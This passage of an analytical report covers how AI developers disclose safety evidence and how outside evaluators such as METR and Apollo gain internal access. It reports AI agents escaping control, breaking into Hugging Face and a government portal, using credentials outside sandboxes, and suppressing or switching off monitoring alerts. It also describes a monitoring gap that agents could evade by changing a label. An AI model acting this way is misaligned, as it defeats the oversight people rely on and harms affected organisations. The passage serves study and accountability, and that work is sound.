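$$1-\frac{\binom{180}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}}\approx 0.89.$$

This protects well against routine falsification of the kind the Gujarat auditors practised. But the safety of a dam or a reactor may depend on a single result. If only one of the 200 is false, the checker has a 10% chance of finding it. To be sure of catching it, she would have to rerun all 200 tests or know in advance which one matters most.

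## What AI developers know and what they publish

AI developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own models, so an outside checker usually has to learn from the company which safety tests matter most. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its internal work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives OpenAI's list of what they might see: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the engineers responsible. Other outsiders generally have to work without this access.

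### What stays inside the company

A developer's most capable model may be one that no customer has used. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had described such a model in its latest risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that by November the company had reached a "Model 4", while the newest model it sold, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a variant of Model 3. His post reviews the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. He adds that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version on sale.

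Developers also keep records of what has gone wrong. California says OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also says this is more incidents than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

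Monitoring data could settle many questions about what agents do, but even the developer's own data may have gaps. After one serious incident, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. In October 2026 it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer with such gaps in its monitoring can truthfully report that it knows of no other incident, even if others have occurred.

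Finally, companies privately estimate where their technology is heading. Anthropic told prospective investors that its internal estimates pointed to AI progress speeding up further, but the passage Mowshowitz quotes gives no figures.

### What reaches the public

Anthropic publishes more than most developers. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company issues a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, and now wants to publish separate reports on its models' behaviour more often. It also has a safety framework of the kind California requires.

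The system cards summarise tests, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a legal argument. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) divides the case for safety into eight claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An outside specialist can therefore challenge the argument one claim at a time. The section also lists limitations, including that models may realise they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Another section covers Claude's own review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is the subject.

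System cards can change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and added a list of corrections two days later. Most were trivial, but one concerned the description of the safeguards on using the model to develop other advanced models. Because Anthropic published the list, readers can see that the account changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, opens with a summary of the company's main judgements about risk.

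| Claim about Opus 5.5 | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested | Send similar requests, although Anthropic tested it without some safeguards that customers' versions have |
| It matches or beats two earlier models on every cybersecurity test reported | Rerun any public test, if the safeguards allow it |
| Anthropic has found no critical way around its safeguards | Refute the reassurance by finding one, but not confirm how hard Anthropic looked |
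| It cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Take the developer's word |
| Internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development because of AI | Take the developer's word, since the measures concern its own staff |
| Outside testing agreed with that finding | Check it if the testers publish |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Follow the argument in the August report, but not inspect most of the evidence |

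Most of the claims that readers can check are about ordinary behaviour, and readers mostly have to trust the developer on the claims that matter most for catastrophic risk. This is partly because a developer could not sensibly let the public test whether a model helps people make weapons. The refusal result is among the more believable claims in the card, because it is unflattering and Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent it.

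A developer can publish a test result without disclosing what result would have changed its decision. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on biological and chemical problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had still not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, partly because no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows how high the numbers would have to be to cross it.

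Some results are also hard to interpret, for both the company and its readers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

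### Two documents in two days

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to state that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

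Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company. But someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. Mowshowitz objects to the card itself. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and he thinks nobody could confidently rule out a factor of 2 on that evidence. The estimate was for the more advanced Model 4, so it does not refute the card, but he considers the two models reasonably close.

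The company put the more alarming sentence in its prospectus because it is legally liable for misleading investors. People who might be harmed by faster AI progress could also read the prospectus, but only if they thought to look there.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Anthropic's documents are unusually detailed, so they are a poor guide to what other developers publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies published after a government summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The researchers published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so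 that others could check them.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria did not fully explain the low scores. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most reserved the right to decide later with phrases such as "may consider". Seven scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions, and without a record of what changed and why, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was justified.

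The study covers only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria are partly their own, since they draw on earlier work by one of the co-authors, and the team works at SaferAI, which promotes this kind of risk management. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, their point about accountability holds. If a framework does not specify what the company will do at a given level of danger, nobody can later show that the company broke it.

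### Incidents and what investors had heard

Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether those warnings cover the harm AI does. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100. For 1,901 of the incidents, the collection included filings from both before and after.

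| Had the company disclosed that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies had covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk Alphabet had never mentioned. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

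Most of this gap comes from how the law defines "material." In *Canterbury*, a fact was material if a reasonable patient would want it, while in securities law the test is whether a reasonable investor would. A lost lawsuit matters to both the investor and the victim, but a weakened press in another country may cost the investor nothing, so it may not count as material under securities law.

The 50% may include types of harm that companies did not foresee, so it is not a rate of concealment. The figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% if any warning about any AI harm counts. On the other hand, almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, so calling those risks "disclosed" is generous. The study also covers only incidents that reached a database, and it could not include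 developers that filed no such reports in the period, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond investor filings to the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment. Like investor filings, this sample leaves out several leading developers that were not listed, some of which discuss misalignment at length. Still, companies evidently acknowledge familiar risks more readily than those they are especially responsible for.

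### Three episodes from 2026

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face therefore disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI published the news quickly, on the following day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and afterwards released its own report and an independent one. But it is unclear when anyone would have learned of the breach if Hugging Face had not noticed it.

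In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government Medicare portal for health statistics, and OpenAI reported the breach to Australia in September. People who read in July that the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented could not have known about the June breach. OpenAI may not have known either. It maintains that it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, which may well be right, but knowing about both breaches would have told people more about the danger than knowing about one.

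The remaining episode reflects better on the company, because private tests revealed a problem before release. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. The public, however, got a one-sentence reason and no test results. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that fails its tests may never get one. If staff keep using such a model internally, the least documented systems could be among the most dangerous. Anthropic's risk reports partly close this gap by including unreleased models.

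Voluntary announcements of precautions have similar limits. On 30 November, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that the public was entitled to know the company's thinking and actions, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Readers can check whether Anthropic keeps to the January date only if the company tells them when training starts, and they cannot check at all whether there was an incident.

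### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, while promising that its tests took place under strict controls. No court has yet tested these allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

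In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, notified affected organisations, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the company has also volunteered some embarrassing facts, including that its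 agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

The figure of 80 losses of control is hard to interpret while the details are private. It might cover 80 break-ins, or mostly trivial cases in which an agent visited a website it should not have. No one has published how many test runs it came from, either. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks the evidence-gathering stage of the lawsuit could produce a fuller account, as it did in the fallout and PFOA cases. A settlement before trial could prevent that.

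### "Low" and "25%"

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" in November.

People in the industry give much larger numbers when they talk about the future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated 10–20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

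These statements are compatible with the ratings, because Anthropic rates the danger from particular models now, whereas Hubinger was estimating the danger from everything the industry might build over ten years. Low risks from individual models could even add up to Hubinger's total. Anthropic issued at least four system cards between June and November 2026, a pace of roughly 100 in ten years. If "low" meant an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per release, the total over 100 releases would be about 9.5%. If it meant 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 0.1%. Anthropic has not published a number for "low", so readers cannot tell which total is closer. The risk could also be negligible for today's models and concentrated in later ones, in which case an accurate "low" now would offer little reassurance about the future.

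An exposed person can still learn something from the verbal rating. It moved in an unwelcome direction while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the company gave its reason for the change. That is decent evidence that people with access to the data had become less sure of themselves, but she cannot tell from the rating whether she would accept the risk.

She can conclude from the percentages that some well-informed people regard extinction as a serious possibility, but she should not treat 10% as a measurement. Axios notes that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on how to model these risks. A developer that wanted to replace "low" with a sound probability would therefore have no agreed method for calculating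 it.

The speakers' interests don't settle how far to discount their risk estimates. A frightening estimate might deter customers or advertise the product's power, and some readers dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's prospectus for investors mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger, but The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports repeated mentions of existential risk in the same filing. Neither article quotes a probability from it.

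### When secrecy is justified

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this information private. One is the risk of misuse, since a full account of how an agent broke into a system could help somebody repeat the attack. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic described four kinds of behaviour but left out some details and the names of the organisations affected, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly because the information could expose weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

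That seems a sensible compromise. The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold instructions, but it rarely justifies withholding the number, dates or severity of incidents. The argument for secrecy gets weaker once the affected organisation has fixed the fault. It is also a poor reason to exclude a vetted examiner, since many employees already know the details and the examiner would be only one more person.

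Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies sometimes claim. A developer may reasonably hide its training methods from competitors, but people do not need to know those methods to understand how often its agents have escaped. An examiner may need to know them and can promise confidentiality, much as a doctor can learn a chemical's identity from its manufacturer in an emergency. OpenAI has offered four outside organisations access to source code and training data, in effect conceding that it can manage the risk of sharing them.

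Developers can also argue that openness would speed up rivals. This reason is the hardest to assess because even a summary might help them. If a company announced that a cheap technique had doubled its models' research ability, competitors would know what to look for, and less careful ones might achieve the same result sooner. That could justify keeping the technique from the public, and perhaps delaying news of the result. But withholding the result also keeps the public from learning that the danger has grown, and the company gains commercially from doing so. The company can still tell an outside examiner who has no stake in a competitor. Evaluators are scarce and may work for several developers, so the company could fairly ask for rules about what information they take from one developer to the next, or require them to work on its premises without copying anything.

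None of these reasons normally justifies hiding evidence from every outsider. The company should not be the only judge of when they apply, because it can redact details that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. An examiner who had read a full risk report could then tell the public whether the redacted passages would have changed its conclusion, without revealing their contents.

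## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An outside evaluator can vouch for a redacted passage only if the company lets her read the original. Until 2026, AI developers rarely gave outsiders access to their internal systems. Evaluators received a finished or nearly finished model, sent it tasks over the internet, and reported how it behaved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside tests as a way to support the company's safety claims and catch its blind spots.

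The company often controlled the report as well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

A finished model may also show no trace of a problem that was visible during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the September 2026 paper on evaluating developers from the inside, reports that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Someone who tests only the final model can't see such a change, or tell whether the company would notice if an agent its own staff use started to misbehave.

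Reading the company's documents helps outside evaluators a little. When METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But they were still checking Anthropic's account of its systems, not the systems themselves.

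### The first visits

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape it if somebody changed the label through a single setting. METR thought that people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure were unlikely to notice the flaw.

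The pilot contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies let METR publish without their approval. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore had METR's judgment of how much the smaller omissions mattered, even though they could not see where each one was.

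The next visit followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI in July and August but spent six. They requested and received a more complete set of agent transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

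OpenAI agreed to this investigation after a public embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer that decides case by case whether to invite evaluators may prefer to invite them when it expects good news. A visit that the company can decline is therefore weak evidence about the months when nobody visited.

### Two pledges and their terms

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), developers pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker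 because a company could arguably keep it by hiring someone to test its models from outside.

The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks thought Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

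Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It has three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

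OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. The terms in the last column below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A few | Six | Six |
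| Time | Six days | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Agent transcripts, but not the model involved | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Answered questions about the data | May share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI provides researchers who can explain the context |
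| Redactions | Any nonpublic information outside the agreed description of scope and terms | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Publication | A joint investigation report | METR's own assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports |
| Money and resources | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee, but companies give it access and free use of their models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |

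METR may publicly say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic excludes model architecture from what it shares because evaluators may also work for its competitors. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The six evaluators are also separated from METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

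Apollo will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models a reason to subvert their safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. When OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo may explain how that affects its conclusions.

Apollo's agreement is stricter about conversations. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But an employee's word is most valuable when no document records the same fact, and in that case OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to attest. Readers would learn that OpenAI had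 refused to attest to something, but not whether it was serious. Apollo presumably also has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it asks for an attestation, and OpenAI might work out who said it.

The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings.

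Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but does not think they keep Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In OpenAI's defence, the company calls this a first phase and has published its procedures while the industry still has no standard ones. It also plans to have Transluce do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

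### Three dismissals

OpenAI's employees have a recent reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, and defended the decision the following week, on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's statement that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

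The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's leadership the day before. They argue that their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and they link their dismissal to their contact with METR. Balesni also wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". All three later described the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

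Both sides could be telling the truth. A researcher can break a rule about sensitive information by giving an evaluator something he believes she needs, and a company can sincerely enforce that rule and still discourage others from helping evaluators. Outsiders would need to know what information the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the information itself secret, but it could let an evaluator with no part in the dispute examine the case and report whether the penalty was normal.

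Whoever is right, employees may be unsure which conversations are safe. If so, they will say less, and an evaluator cannot easily tell whether they are holding back or have nothing to report. Clear written permission to speak to evaluators would help, as would the private interviews that METR proposed.

### Twice as fast

On 5 November METR published the most important result so far from inside access. Between 12 August and 29 October, in a project separate from that of the six-person team at Anthropic, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

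The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it was very unsure of that share. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees using the best internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast. METR also warned that the index covers tasks with easily verified results, so it may overstate real progress, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

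Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves), Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible obstacles. Readers therefore cannot tell why METR changed its mind.

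Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he thought publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for redacting methods, but it is less clear that it justifies redacting most of the evidence, and only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge that.

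Readers can check part of the finding by plotting the scores of released models, which are public. But METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a model called Haiku 5.5 because METR also counted unreleased models, whose scores outsiders cannot reproduce. The public therefore has to take this new information on trust. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

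The missing evidence matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Suppose the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace due to AI is

$$1+0.8\times(2-1)=1.8$$

times the old one, just below the threshold. If the overall pace is 2.25 times the old one, the same calculation gives exactly 2. Both totals lie well within METR's range, so the public figures cannot settle the matter. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and from Anthropic's framework that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. A second evaluator who read the same unredacted evidence could say whether he agreed, and then readers would not have to depend on METR alone.

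METR published one conclusion that readers can use without seeing the evidence. It read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. No reader of the public report could have discovered this. METR revealed nothing that would help a competitor, and people who had relied on the public report learned which way to correct it.

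### Proposals for better terms

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refuses a request should give its reasons. The paper favours continuous assessment, because a company may change its models and monitoring soon after a short visit ends. Where that isn't possible, it suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents.

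Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but would have no say over the conclusions, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a redaction affected those conclusions. The developer would also publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted, and a named senior employee would be accountable for its response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body and, as the system matures, to a government.

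Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this, but its redaction categories may be broader than they sound. The categories Amodei proposed in September include commercially sensitive information, which is one of the two reasons McCandlish gave for redacting so much of the November report. If the final categories are similar, the new terms would still allow the same redactions, although METR could now object publicly.

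The paper also acknowledges that volunteering may put companies at a disadvantage. An evaluator's notes can end up in court, just as a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers that admit no evaluators avoid this risk. The paper discusses letting developers withdraw before publication to encourage them to take part, but points out that they could then suppress bad findings. It recommends guarantees that they cannot block publication. A legal requirement for every large developer would remove the disadvantage of volunteering.

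### Whom the evaluators serve

Anthropic and OpenAI, not the people exposed to the risks of AI, chose these evaluators. Even Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to commission a yearly audit, lets the developer hire the auditor. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. But bank examiners work for a government that voters can replace, as do the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

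This matters little when an evaluator only verifies a claim, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's public report with the private one, but it matters more when an evaluator and a company decide together which facts about a danger the public will hear.

Loyalty is also hard to secure. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it cannot do them unless companies keep giving it access. Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more direct interest because Anthropic will pay it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this arrangement and notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion in this work over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not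 depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic may be a minor client for Accenture as a whole, but it could matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the work.

To judge Apollo's independence from OpenAI, a reader would need to know whether it receives any payment besides tools and computing power. Goodfire's independence is doubtful because its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI. However, Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI proposal to buy it for more than \$5 billion, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Pollution audits in Gujarat became more truthful when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors and someone rechecked the readings. None of the arrangements at AI companies described here yet has all of those features.

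METR's team at Anthropic has the best access to primary evidence, but it has only six people. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. At OpenAI the evaluators see less, and each group sees a different part. METR is also the freest to publish what it finds, at least at Anthropic. Apollo can report an unwelcome conclusion but may have to leave out the evidence. Transluce says nothing publicly about internal models, which are the ones the public knows least about.

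No evaluator can stop a company from training or using a model, but evaluators can persuade a company to act on their warnings. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious flaws that METR found in March, though METR's report describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused. On 10 November, five days after METR's finding, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, and later that month it delayed the next stage of training. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR contributed to either decision. Like the family beside the chemical plant, people exposed to AI need the warning to reach someone with the power to act, and under the present agreements that is usually the company.

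Evaluators who accept such terms can reply that partial access is better than none. Krell, for all his doubts, would rather have the six than not, and the March pilot is good evidence for this view, because one person found real flaws in three weeks. But the value of a clean report depends on how much the evaluators saw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, that evaluators see half of its systems, and that they catch 80% of the problems in the half they see. They would then miss 60% of all serious problems. If they never raise false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to

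$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8}\approx 0.13.$$

If evaluators saw everything, a clean report would lower the risk to about 5%. A reader who mistakes a clean report based on limited access for one based on full access will think her risk is less than half what it is, so evaluators need to publish what they were not allowed to see along with what they found.

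## Surveys of the public and of experts

An evaluator's report informs only the people who understand it. Researchers have measured understanding mainly in clinical trials, where investigators explain the study, an ethics committee reviews the consent form, and participants can ask questions before they sign. Few people who live with a company's hazard get comparable explanations and safeguards.

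### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that questioned trial participants or the parents of children in trials.

| What participants understood | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% | 70.6 to 80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8 to 79.8 |
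| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5 to 75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4 to 75.4 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3 to 65.0 |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4 to 67.6 |
| That chance decided which treatment they got | 52.1% | 41.3 to 62.7 |

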